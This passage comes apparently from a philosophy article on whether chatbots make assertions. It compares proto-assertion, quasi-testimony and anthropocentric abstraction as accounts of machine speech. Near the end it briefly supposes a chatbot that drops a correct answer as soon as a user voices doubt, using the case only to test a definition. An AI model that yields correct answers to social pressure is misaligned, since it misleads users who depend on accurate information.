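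Williams and Bayne's definition also admits too much if we take it literally. Butlin and Viebahn's self-correcting thermometer has some of the features of an asserter, so it should count as a proto-asserter. The abilities it lacks are a good reason to place it lower on the scale than a chatbot or a child, but Williams and Bayne don't say where the scale begins. A vague boundary is not a serious fault in itself, since ordinary concepts such as baldness have one too. The larger problem is that the features differ in kind, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. For example, a toddler cares about more things than a chatbot does, but a chatbot is better at explaining itself. Williams and Bayne take no position on which is closer to full assertion, although they think it plausible that the toddler is.

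Another difference between a toddler and a chatbot is that adults correct a toddler partly because she will soon be a full participant in conversation, and they treat her a little as if she already were. Sparrow was not developing into a full participant once its training was over. The word "proto-assertion" can still apply to a stage in the history of machines, rather than in the history of one machine. Williams and Bayne expect proto-asserters to fall somewhere between answerphones, which assert nothing, and the most sophisticated machines of the distant future, which will assert things as we do.

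Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller have proposed a broader category, "quasi-testimony", for machine output that people designed to resemble testimony and that meets a standard like those for human testimony. Recorded announcements and the dates that cameras print on photographs both qualify. This category avoids difficult questions about understanding and interests, but Williams and Bayne object that it doesn't capture what is distinctive about chatbots. Fine-tuning a chatbot for correctness would help it meet that standard, just as setting a camera's clock would help the camera meet it.

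### Changing the concept of assertion

Cappelen and Dever suspect that philosophers' theories of assertion include too many features of human life. They recommend removing whatever is merely typical of human speakers, a process they call "anthropocentric abstraction", and predict that the resulting notion of asserting or saying will fit machine-learning systems.

There are precedents for such changes. People once knew of flight only in animals that beat their wings. When aeroplanes appeared, it was reasonable to say that they flew, because beating wings turned out to be only one way of staying in the air. Perhaps having a reputation to lose is only one way of being a reliable participant in conversation. Löhr would likewise rather broaden the concept of responsibility than deny that chatbots speak.

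Williams and Bayne are sceptical about Cappelen and Dever's proposal. Its defenders would have to produce a revised theory of assertion and show that it is better than existing ones, and Cappelen and Dever have done neither. Williams and Bayne also doubt that existing theories are too human-centred, or that the best theory will classify current chatbots as full asserters.

The missing theory is a serious problem, because different revisions would give different results. One could define an assertion as any output whose function is to tell hearers how things are. A chatbot fine-tuned for correctness could then make assertions where its training selected for truth, while its pre-trained version usually could not. But talking clocks would make assertions too. To exclude them, one could add that the speaker must respond to challenges on their merits. A chatbot that abandoned the answer "Canberra"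 as soon as a user expressed doubt would then have trouble qualifying, whatever its training had rewarded. If the theory also required the speaker to have something to lose, it would no longer be a revision, because it would give the same answer as Butlin and Viebahn's.
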